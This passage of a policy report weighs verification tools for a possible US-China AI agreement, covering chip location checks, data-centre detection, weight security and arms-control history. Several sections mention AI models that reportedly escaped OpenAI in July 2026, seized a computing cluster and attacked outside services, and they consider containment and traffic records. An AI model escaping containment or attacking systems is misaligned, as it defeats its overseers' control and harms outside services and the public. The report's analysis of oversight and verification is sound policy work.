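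The law would create more demand for research later. Within two years, and then annually for three more, the department would have to study how well the checks resist tampering and estimate what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. The department could then take up to two years to require something stronger. Hardened location checks might therefore become compulsory only about four years after the law passes.

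### What the H20 dispute shows

In July 2025, China's top cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator wanted to know whether the chip contained a backdoor, a hidden way around its security. American calls for location checks on chips prompted the questioning, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World. The Chip Security Act was then only a bill and Nvidia had released no location software, so the proposal alone was enough to raise suspicion.

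Nvidia denied the accusation. When it announced its tracking software that December, it stressed that customers would install the program themselves, that the program could not change a chip's settings, and that anyone would be able to inspect the code. It added that its chips have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

The later sales are harder to interpret. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 results, a less reliable source than Nvidia's own accounts, says the expected H20 orders never came. President Trump then agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China, but foreign policy experts doubted that Beijing would let companies buy it. A year later, Eastland reports, Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 under licence and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had just made $2.4 billion there in three months from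 less advanced chips. American licensing rules or a Chinese preference for domestic chips could explain much of this without any dispute over backdoors.

The episode is therefore better evidence about trust than about trade. Beijing objected that an American company might be able to query a chip inside a Chinese building. Nobody had offered it a tool that both countries designed. Its suspicion would still be reasonable if the United States proposed Fleet Intelligence as a treaty tool, because Nvidia issues the certificates and runs the service that decides whether a chip passes. Huizenga's text also exempts chips inside the United States, so the scheme would give China no information about American data centres.

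The suspicion also has a history. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which gave the US government a backdoor into encrypted phone calls. In 1994 an AT&T researcher showed that a design flaw allowed unauthorised access, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The center opposes the location bill partly for this reason and also doubts that the checks would work at scale.

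Aarne and Petrie describe ways to recover from such distrust. Experts from several countries could review an existing design and demand a justification for each choice, though a very suspicious state might insist on a new, jointly designed one. Two blocs could each supply a security processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips, so that each had a motive to make the casing hard to defeat. Duplication might raise the cost of security from, for example, 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. Delay is a bigger problem than the added cost, because the joint work could begin only once the governments were willing to do it.

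### The argument for using the tools early

Supporters of early use can argue that the only alternative to a flawed, one-sided tool may be having none. An industry group that included Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but by the end of 2026 Nvidia was requiring it of customers on several continents. Engineers learn from such a rollout how often checks fail for innocent reasons and what data centre operators will tolerate. These lessons could lower the cost of monitoring, and in Gan's model that cost can determine whether an agreement starts.

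Smugglers also provide the hostile testing that laboratory experiments lack. The people with the hair dryer had real money at stake, and their trick is directly relevant to how treaty inspectors should count chips. If the bill becomes law, officials will study ways to defeat the checks every year. Aarne and Petrie expect any future international body to start with a rough standard based on existing technology, and they think it could adapt existing software and chip designs most easily. Physical protection against tampering is most likely to need a fresh start, because experts have no equally rigorous way to confirm that it works.

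But the lessons may not be shared. The annual reports can have a classified annex, and a government that finds a flaw in its own tracking system has good reason to hide it from the country it is tracking. That country also gets years of practice at evading the system. Companies might meet the legal requirement with audits and inventories, without improving the chips.

The argument is strongest for components that a rival can examine for itself. Nvidia has published the code that runs on customers' machines, so a Chinese engineer can read it. But reading the code doesn't help the engineer check the certificates or the remote service, which only Nvidia controls. Researchers would learn the same engineering lessons from a tracking system whose owners could replace that service with their own, and such a system would do less damage to a later agreement.

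### Finding undeclared data centres

IFP wants US intelligence agencies to find a rival's undeclared data centres by combining intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of chip sales. It compares this to the way the agencies track nuclear material to support international inspectors.

The Bangkok case shows how simple accounting could help. US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed for its $2.5 billion of servers, or about one megawatt for every $25 million. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. An analyst with sales records and a list of sites could compare the two and ask where the missing servers were. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is no reason for suspicion.

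This intelligence helps immediately in an arms race, because a government that can see its rival's capacity is less likely to overestimate or underestimate it. Engadget, citing Bloomberg, reported that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres that could house 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. An estimate like this gives a government a number to plan around, though finding the buildings doesn't show what the chips are used for.

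A treaty would need nearly the same capability, but verification research contributes less to it than that overlap suggests. A probe clamped to a power cable is useless to someone who can't enter the site. Work on how much computation a given amount of power allows could be more useful if analysts can estimate a building's power from its heat. Most of the money would go to collecting intelligence, which governments already do for other reasons. Knowing more about a rival's capacity can also make a race more dangerous, as in the earlier example of two companies that stop being careful once they learn that their race is close.

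### Protecting models and data

A company that spends billions on an AI model wants to protect its weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who copies them could run the model. IFP expects spies, rival companies and AI agents to want such models more as AI research becomes automated. It recommends that US agencies agree on security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility. Cloud customers similarly want to keep their data from the company that owns the machines, and Microsoft's protected computing service already meets some of that demand.

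Work on preventing model theft overlaps most with treaty tools. The previous section described re-running samples of a model's answers to stop someone smuggling the model out in them. A treaty verifier would re-run samples to confirm that the declared model produced the declared answers, but the calculation is much the same. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed would also help with both theft prevention and treaty verification, because limits on how secret results leave a data centre also apply to stolen weights.

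The tools might also help a company contain its own AI, which it needs to do whether or not it has a rival. When OpenAI's test models escaped in July 2026, they took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, according to IFP. A trustworthy record of all traffic would not have stopped the attack, but investigators could have used it to reconstruct what left the cluster.

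Commercial demand alone may not produce security good enough for a treaty. Aarne and Petrie note that chip-makers rush new products to market and that most buyers cannot judge how secure a chip is. They think a patient, open process reviewed by outside experts would produce more secure chips. Public or philanthropic research money could fund security work that customers would not pay for.

Better security could also help a later agreement. In Gan's main example, the follower makes most of its early progress by picking up the leader's methods, and theft accounts for an unknown share of this. If the leader prevented the theft, the follower would take longer to overtake a paused leader. The response window would then be longer, so lighter monitoring would be enough to deter a breakout.

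### Companies and regulators checking AI developers

AI companies that distrust one another face a small version of the treaty problem. IFP thinks they could agree on precautions that are worthwhile only if all of them adopt them. Amodo suggests they might want to prove, for example, that the model doing a company's internal research is the same one that passed certain safety tests, or that training uses agreed code and data. The companies would keep their models, their customers' data and the test questions secret.

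A verification system that worked among American AI companies would be good preparation for a treaty, because the companies are rivals and none controls the check. Relying on Nvidia's signature is a shortcut that would not carry over, however. American companies can all accept it as neutral because they mostly buy their chips from Nvidia, but two governments could not. Amodo is testing tools that avoid this problem by re-running recorded work.

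The evidence is still limited to pilots. An agreement among American companies would also not bind Chinese developers, which limits how much the Americans would be willing to give up. The benefit is therefore largest for precautions that do little to slow anyone down.

Governments auditing their own companies need verification tools less, because they can threaten legal action. IFP supports the provisions of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, that would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. A separate bill would strengthen whistleblower protections. Auditors working under such laws would rely on documents, interviews and penalties. Attestation could help them in narrower ways, such as confirming that the model a company submitted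 for testing is the one it uses.

### What a treaty could reuse

The table sorts the uses by how much of their technology rival governments could reuse to verify a treaty. Where the tools are shared, the governments could use much the same ones. Where they are partly shared, the governments could reuse components but would have to rebuild whatever one side controls. Where they are separate, a treaty would depend mainly on other methods.

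| Use without a treaty | Who benefits | Evidence by late 2026 | Overlap with treaty tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks on exported chips | US government, some cloud companies | Product in use, effect on smuggling unclear | Partly shared: signed chip identity is reusable, Nvidia's control of the check is not |
| Intelligence on undeclared data centres | The government that collects it | Press reports of sites in western China | Shared, though it draws little on laboratory research |
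| Preventing theft of model weights | AI developers | Tests on open models, gateway simulated | Shared |
| Protecting cloud customers' data | Customers and cloud companies | Commercial product | Partly shared: treaties need stronger protection and a neutral signature |
| Companies checking one another | Companies that want joint precautions | Pilots only | Shared if the checks re-run recorded work, partly shared if they rely on Nvidia |
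| Audits by a company's own government | Regulators and the public | State laws, federal bills | Mostly separate |

Location checking has the most political support of these uses in 2026, but it overlaps only partly with what a treaty requires, and the one-sided version has already caused a dispute. The uses that overlap most have less political support or, in the case of intelligence, need little laboratory research. A government that funded only what it wanted for itself would probably lack some of the tools a treaty requires.

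### How much this is worth in each race

Gan's payoffs can give a rough scale for these benefits. A tool that helps only its owner changes who is likely to win. In the arms race example, the winner of an open race gets 2.2 and the loser gets −0.2, so each percentage point added to a country's chance of winning raises its expected payoff by 0.024 and lowers its rival's by the same amount. In the winner-take-all example, the payoffs are 5.8 and −0.2, so each point changes the expected payoffs by 0.06.

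A tool that makes the race itself safer, for instance by helping companies contain their own models, benefits both countries. The comparison below assumes a five-percentage-point improvement in each case, a round number chosen for convenience rather than measured. The last row uses Gan's baseline monitoring cost of η = 27 and gives the gain at the start of the pause.

| Change | Arms race | Winner-take-all race |
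|---|---|---|
| One country's chance of winning rises by five points | +0.12 for that country, −0.12 for its rival | +0.30 for that country, −0.30 for its rival |
| Chance of catastrophe falls by five points | +0.15 for each | +0.30 for each |
| Verified pause, after paying for monitoring | +0.64 for each | +0.66 for each |

In the arms race, location checks and intelligence would have to raise a country's chance of winning by about 27 percentage points to be worth as much to it as a verified pause. That is much more than anyone could reasonably expect from catching smugglers. The benefit without a treaty is modest, and only part of it would come from research, since much of the technology already exists.

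In the winner-take-all race, a gain of 11 points in the chance of winning would be enough, so one-sided uses look better compared with a pause. They are worth most to a leader that wants to stay ahead and has no interest in an agreement. But a leader that rates its chances at 92 percent can gain at most eight points, worth 0.48. Its rival would lose whatever the leader gained, and third countries would still face a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

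The value of the research therefore depends on who funds it. For the US Commerce Department, a location check that keeps chips out of China counts as a success in either race. On these payoffs, a foundation that gave both countries' welfare equal weight would gain nothing from the same check, but it would gain from a tool that kept an escaped model from leaving a data centre in either country.

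## What earlier arms control shows about research done before a treaty

The payoffs in these models are invented, but governments have made this kind of investment before. The United States spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ways to detect secret nuclear explosions, starting four years before the first test-ban treaty and 37 years before the treaty that banned every test. Another research programme produced methods that nobody has used, and the American government concluded that no available method would work for biological weapons.

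### Project Vela and the treaty of 1963

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating an end to nuclear testing. Seismologists from both blocs met in Geneva that year and the next to compare instruments and discuss what size of explosion they could detect. By 1959, according to *Seismograph diplomacy*, political aims were influencing both sides' scientific arguments, and the experts failed to agree.

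Underground tests were the hardest to verify because an underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. The two send out different mixes of waves, since an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. Scientists could not yet detect that difference from thousands of kilometres away, and the National Academies describe the science of the time as "relatively primitive".

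A panel of scientists working at the State Department's request proposed a research programme called Vela Uniform. On 2 September 1959 the Defense Department began the work and provided funds to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). The programme aimed to detect smaller explosions, tell them from earthquakes, and develop methods for inspecting a suspected site (National Research Council, *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring*, 1997).

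Bates (1961) reported in *Vela Uniform* that spending had risen from $10 million in the first year to a rate of about $66 million in the second, roughly $700 million in today's money. He called the project the largest in earth science in the country. The National Research Council puts all spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, about three years of spending at the 1961 rate, so either the peak was short or the two figures count different things. From 1970 to 1987, ARPA's seismic research budgets totaled another $262 million, not adjusted for inflation, and ranged from $8 million to $31 million a year.

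Some of the money paid for seven underground nuclear explosions, which the United States set off between 1963 and 1971 to learn what their signals looked like. Some of it paid for a worldwide network of identical seismographs, which grew to about 120 stations. The United States gave the instruments to other countries as a contribution to basic seismology, without disclosing the network's full surveillance purpose. The data transformed seismology and helped establish the theory of plate tectonics. But if a government hid the purpose of AI monitoring equipment in the same way, it would confirm the suspicions Beijing voiced about the H20 chip.

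In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. This fits the idea that governments ban what they can check, though they may also have left out underground tests because they wanted to continue them.

Vela's contribution to that treaty is harder to establish. DARPA's *Vela* describes a second branch of the project, which built satellites to detect the light and electromagnetic pulse of an explosion in the atmosphere. The first pair was launched only after the signing, so the satellites cannot have given the signatories their confidence at the time, although expecting to have them soon may have helped.

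The Vela research began before the treaty, but after negotiations had started and diplomats had asked for it. Vela is therefore good evidence for funding AI verification research while governments are negotiating, but weaker evidence for funding it in the hope that they will one day negotiate.

### Three stations in Kazakhstan

Underground testing continued for three more decades. From 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union observed a limit of 150 kilotons per test, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, under agreements they had signed but not ratified. American officials doubted whether they could measure the yield of Soviet tests accurately enough to enforce even that limit.

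In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, bypassed its own government and agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. The project aimed to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban and to improve estimates of the size of tests, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The two sides signed the agreement on 28 May. On 9 July a team from three American universities set up the first station near the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan (*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*).

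The scientists were able to place instruments beside a rival's most sensitive test site in only six weeks because seismology had matured over 27 years of funding. They built the stations to specifications that American researchers had already proposed for a global network. This is the best historical example of the option value described earlier.

The stations gave the Americans useful data on the size of Soviet tests but did not lead to a test ban. The US government still doubted that it could detect violations and argued that it needed to keep testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union*. The Soviet leadership had its own motives, and told the Communist Party's propaganda department to publicise the project.

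From 1982 to 1990, American and Soviet negotiators revised the verification rules for the two unratified agreements. Their work produced new procedures and changed American attitudes to Soviet compliance. But van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in the American measurements and then presented it as a fatal flaw in seismic monitoring. Every AI monitoring tool will also have an error rate, which opponents of an agreement could use in the same way. Research can reduce the uncertainty, but it also produces the error figures that critics quote.

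### A monitoring system for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. According to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation that prepares the treaty's verification, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it by July 2026. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have all ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not.

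The organisation has built most of the monitoring system anyway. The planned system has 337 facilities to detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases in the atmosphere. Within hours of a suspected explosion, member states receive its location, time, depth and size. The organisation costs about $130 million a year and has nearly 300 staff.

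Floyd (2026) says in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the CTBTO's monitoring system can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. It can also clear a country suspected of testing. When social media users claimed that two tremors in Iran in late 2024 were secret tests, the CTBTO's analysts found that they were consistent with natural earthquakes.

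However, the treaty bans explosions of any size, and Floyd told reporters that his organisation is "way less confident" about detecting explosions below 500 tonnes, as Rudaw reported. In early 2026 he responded to reports that a country had carried out tests of a few hundred tonnes on 22 June 2020. The network had recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day, but an explosion of that size could fall below what it reliably detects. Inspectors have no right to look for evidence on the ground until the treaty is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts practised such an inspection in the Namibian desert, the third exercise of its kind after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

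The network has survived a serious political breakdown. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, but Floyd told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, an interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that Russia still runs the 32 facilities on its territory and sends their data to Vienna. The last of the 32 was certified shortly after the revocation. Governments also value the data apart from the treaty. Tsunami warning centres receive it almost immediately, and scientists use it to study earthquakes, monsoons and whales.

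It is uncertain how much the monitoring system has contributed to the near-absence of nuclear testing. Countries carried out more than 2,000 tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since, and a country that tests above the detection threshold can now expect the world to know within hours. But the major powers had their own reasons to stop, including the data they already had from earlier tests. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported that in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and detection does not deter a government that is willing to test openly.

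The United States kept funding test-ban research after the treaty was signed. In the 1997 budget year, the Energy Department's programme had $69.6 million, including $45.1 million for satellites and $11.6 million for seismology, and a new Defense Department office had $29.1 million. But funding for outside researchers was unreliable. One Air Force programme faced a budget fight every year, and many leading seismologists chose not to take part. Years of low funding could do more damage to AI verification, a tiny field, than they did to seismology, which could draw on the many earthquake researchers at universities.

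### Warheads behind an information barrier

Soon after the test ban opened for signature, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began working on a way for the agency to confirm that plutonium and uranium from the two countries' dismantled weapons never went back into warheads. The shape and composition of the material were secret, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons forbids nuclear powers to help others build a bomb, so inspectors had to verify the material without being allowed to see it.

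The work, called the Trilateral Initiative, ran from 1996 to 2002 and involved 98 trilateral events. Shea, who led the IAEA's part of it, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the experts first looked for a measuring technique that could not extract any secret from the object, and found none. They settled on an information barrier, a sealed system that takes detailed measurements but shows the inspector only whether the object passes.

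For plutonium, the system made three checks:

1. Gamma rays from the container show whether it holds plutonium at all.
2. The same rays show whether there is at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, which is typical of weapons material.
3. Neutron counts, combined with the gamma-ray measurements, show whether the mass exceeds an agreed minimum.

The experts also had to decide how many containers to check. They assumed that a country might change the strategic balance by withdrawing about 1 percent of the monitored stock. If 1 percent of the containers are missing, about 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing container, by the sampling formula used earlier for AI jobs.

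By November 2001 the two governments were close to accepting a model agreement. Shea blames the project's end on the new Bush and Putin administrations, which were less interested, and on a separate plutonium deal that had already drawn attention away from it. In 2002 the parties declared the project a success and closed it, leaving each country to make its own arrangement with the IAEA. Their final report found no technical obstacle. Shea and Rockwood later argued that the model agreement could still be the basis for a new one.

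Shea had worked on the project for six years, so he has reason to judge it generously. Even by his account, the experts had not settled some practical details. The two sides also chose a modest goal of confirming that a container held weapons-grade material, not that it held a warhead. But if he is right about the main point, research can succeed technically and still yield nothing for decades because the governments that paid for it have changed. The tools also had little use outside an agreement, because nobody else needed to verify plutonium through a barrier. Seismographs, by contrast, were useful to every country with earthquakes.

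### Biological weapons, where verification looked impossible

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no formal system for checking compliance. In 1991 its members asked a group of scientists to study possible checks. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) calls the group's results "vague and inconclusive". Members still spent six and a half years negotiating a verification protocol. The instructions asked for measures that were reliable and cost-effective but also "as non-intrusive as possible" (Dando and Whitby, 2025).

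On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) explains the decision by comparison with chemical weapons. Few factories make the ingredients for chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. If inspectors find an undeclared one, they have reason to be suspicious. Almost any sizeable biology laboratory, however, could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed constantly.

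Mahley's government had also asked whether the most intrusive inspections physically possible would solve the problem, and concluded that they would not. Inspections would, however, expose the country's defences against biological attack and its companies' trade secrets. Even a laboratory's total capacity could reveal how large a market its owner expected.

Critics considered the rejection a serious mistake. In December of that year, the United States was the only country that wanted to end the negotiating group's mandate, according to the Arms Control Association. Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia, which he and others suspected of breaking the convention, wanted definitions that would have protected its activities. Other countries, led by Iran, India, Pakistan and China, wanted to abolish export controls. Any of these countries could block a text that did not meet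 its demands. Ward is openly hostile to these governments, but the unresolved disputes over the text support his view that verification was only one of several obstacles.

More research might have narrowed the disagreement about what inspections could find. The 1991 group wrote a report on possible measures, a much smaller effort than Vela's explosions, instruments and worldwide network. But if Mahley was right about the thousands of interchangeable laboratories, research on any reasonable budget would not have produced an adequate check.

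AI development poses both kinds of problem. A training run on 100,000 chips resembles the chemical factory, because few sites can host it and an undeclared one would look suspicious. An experiment with a new algorithm on a few dozen chips resembles the biology laboratory. As algorithms improve, more of the dangerous work moves to small sites, so verification research is most likely to be useful for rules about large computing clusters, while such clusters are still necessary.

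### Why governments with nothing to hide refuse inspectors

Mahley's worry about exposing defences is an example of a general problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even when a limit would save both of them money, because inspections would expose their military secrets. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

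In their model, country A suspects that country B will arm in secret. In each period, B's attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. Arming costs B an amount k, and success would leave it better off by G than being punished. S is what the two countries save by avoiding an arms race, and B's reward for complying can come only out of that saving. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, a deal that B will keep exists if

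[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, since A withdraws it either when it detects the attempt or when B reveals its new weapons. The right side is what B expects to gain. With the illustrative values S = 5, G = 20 and k = 0.5, A must be able to detect the attempt at least 22 percent of the time if it has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, and at least 63 percent of the time if that chance is 20 percent.

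This sets a minimum for how open B must be, and the second condition sets a maximum. The more B reveals, the better A would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose B can safely allow a detection rate of up to 40 percent. A deal is then possible with the slower weapon, which needs 22 percent, but not with the faster one. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, there would be no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would always be possible, even with imperfect monitoring and however tempting it was to cheat.

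Coe and Vaynman's model treats the cost of running inspections, the main obstacle in Gan's, as negligible compared with the cost of arming. If they are right, a cheaper inspection tool won't help unless it also reveals less about the inspected state.

The evidence for this argument comes from negotiations in three periods. The arms races of those periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

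| Negotiation | What a reliable check required | What it would also have exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Spies and press reports | Nothing new | Naval treaties |
| Air and land forces between the world wars | Close inspection | Britain's depleted stocks of war material | No agreement |
| Iraq's weapons, 1990–2003 | Access to palaces and security offices | How to overthrow Saddam Hussein | No lasting deal, then war |
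| American and Soviet missiles, 1964 | More than either side could see alone | Military secrets | No agreement |
| American and Soviet missiles, a few years later | Spy satellites | Nothing new | SALT I treaty |
| Medium-range missiles, 1980–83 | Inspections anywhere at any time | Stealth technology, other missile designs | No agreement |
| Medium-range missiles, 1985–87 | Limited inspections and a sensor at one factory | Little | INF Treaty |

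The Iraqi case shows how much harm the problem can do. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence officers had joined earlier inspection teams while their government was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons. Inspections that gathered information only about weapons might have removed a cause of the 2003 invasion.

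The warship and satellite cases suggest that the most useful research often removes the need for inspectors. Satellites were developed for espionage but also made SALT I possible. Seismographs have a similar advantage, because the waves from an explosion cross borders and reveal little else about the country that set it off. AI training has no equivalent signal that would make on-site instruments unnecessary.

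The theory has weaknesses as an explanation of history. Officials who dislike a deal can use secrecy as an excuse, and some seem to have done so in the INF negotiations. The Soviet leadership concluded that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This change of mind, which did not depend on any new instrument, helped to bring about the treaty. Vaynman herself now emphasises another cause. In her 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues that political changes in a country, such as a new leader or unrest, can create uncertainty that makes an agreement possible.

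### Checks designed to keep secrets

The sensor at the Soviet missile factory was an early attempt to avoid the trade-off. The factory also made missiles that the treaty allowed, and the sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the check good enough. The information barrier in the Trilateral Initiative followed the same principle of revealing only what the check needs, as do many of the AI proposals described earlier, such as the gateway that sends out only hashes and the AI inspector that answers yes or no.

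This approach has worked in the sense that two hostile governments accepted it and signed a treaty, but it does not completely remove the trade-off. The owner has to believe that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to believe that the owner has not rigged it to pass everything. An inspector who can open the device to check it might also read the secret measurements. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, which nobody has built yet, addresses both worries more explicitly than the arms controllers of the 1990s did.

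Such devices also protect only the information they measure. People still have to enter the building to install the equipment and check that nobody has bypassed it, and they will see the building's location, how it is guarded and how many chips it holds. Coe and Vaynman propose a neutral third party that reports only whether each side is complying. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq were meant to play that role, but the United States reportedly used their access for its own purposes. An AI verification body would face suspicion from the start that its access could be misused in the same way.

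The problem is more severe when military and civilian work share a building. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, inspectors could closely monitor Iran's civilian reactors and enrichment plants, but its military bases were outside the agreed monitoring. An AI agreement could make a similar compromise by covering commercial data centres and excluding military ones. It would then need some other assurance that the military sites were too small to matter. This compromise would not be possible if armed forces and companies shared the same data centres.

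### Few cases, and chips that do not last

The record is too thin to estimate how often verification research proves useful. It contains only one large, sustained programme begun before a treaty. A partial ban followed after four years, and a full ban, still not in force, after 37. Nobody knows what would have happened without the programme. Historians also write more about research that preceded famous treaties than about instruments that were never used in one, so the cases that are easy to find probably make the research look more useful than it was. An analysis on War on the Rocks recommends looking beyond American and Russian experience, and finds that countries have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Waiting for friendlier relations is therefore a doubtful reason to delay research, though this doesn't show that the research would have helped.

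Nuclear tests also had no customers, whereas AI chips earn their owners money every hour. A check that slows the chips down or exposes a company's methods therefore has a commercial cost that a seismograph in Kazakhstan did not. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma governments face when they want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

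Seismologists also had the advantage that the earth stayed the same, so a method that could tell explosions from earthquakes in 1965 still worked in 1985. Chip designs change within a few years. Training efficiency could also improve tenfold a year, which IFP thinks is possible. At that rate, the compute needed to train a given model would fall 10,000-fold in four years, the time between Vela's start and the first treaty. A tool built around today's chips or thresholds could be obsolete before diplomats needed it, so funding needs to continue after a prototype works.

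Because AI chips are replaced quickly, ordinary purchases could spread verification features through the world's data centres within several years if manufacturers built them into a new generation. Test-ban monitors, by contrast, had to negotiate, build and maintain their stations one at a time. They certified the first in 2000, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*, and in early 2026 they still had 30 left to certify.

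## Whether an agreement is politically reachable in 2026, and whether research changes that

By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. They had not agreed to limit how either country develops AI. A July analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called binding agreements with strong enforcement "probably not possible right now". In November Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

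Some researchers think that better verification tools would improve these odds. Others think the tools help only after two governments already want a limit.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, recounts. They made little progress. Foreign Ministry officials led the Chinese delegation instead of technical experts, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*

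At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. The Chinese announcement gave no details of its scope. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while China's ambassador in Washington spoke of a "race to the top" on safety. Both countries could easily share Bessent's goal because it did not require either of them to restrain itself.

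The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged both governments to use their next meeting, in September, to gain time for research on controlling AI. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed a more modest step, a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). A few days later the presidents announced a channel for such incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both governments' wording, which is almost identical except that the American text calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name.

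As of 16 November, the incident channel was still not operating and officials relied on direct contact between senior figures, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That accord, the San Francisco Declaration, commits the United States and nine partners to protect AI supply chains. China is not a member and objected to "closed, exclusive groupings".

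Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, but the governments did not put this in any written statement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

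Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current applications. They do not expect governments to adopt it soon.

| Step | What it commits governments to | Does compliance need checking? |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, May and September 2026 | Exchanging views | No |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Notifying each other of AI incidents | Not to send a warning, but perhaps to believe one |
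| Exchange of testing methods, planned for November 2026 | Sharing ways to test models before release | No |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Protecting supply chains | No, it sets no limit on the signatories' own AI |
| Human control of military AI, November 2026 | Involving a person in major military decisions | Yes, but no method exists |
| Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | Restricting the scale of training and dangerous research | Yes, throughout |

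The incident channel could create a use for verification tools even without a limit on AI. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks what would happen if AI agents like those that escaped from OpenAI got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A denial over a hotline would prove little, because a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it. Records that the other side could check, such as those from the network gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, might make an honest denial more believable.

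### What leaders want

A government may refuse a limit on AI because it fears that its rival will cheat, or because it would rather win. Verification helps mainly with the fear of cheating.

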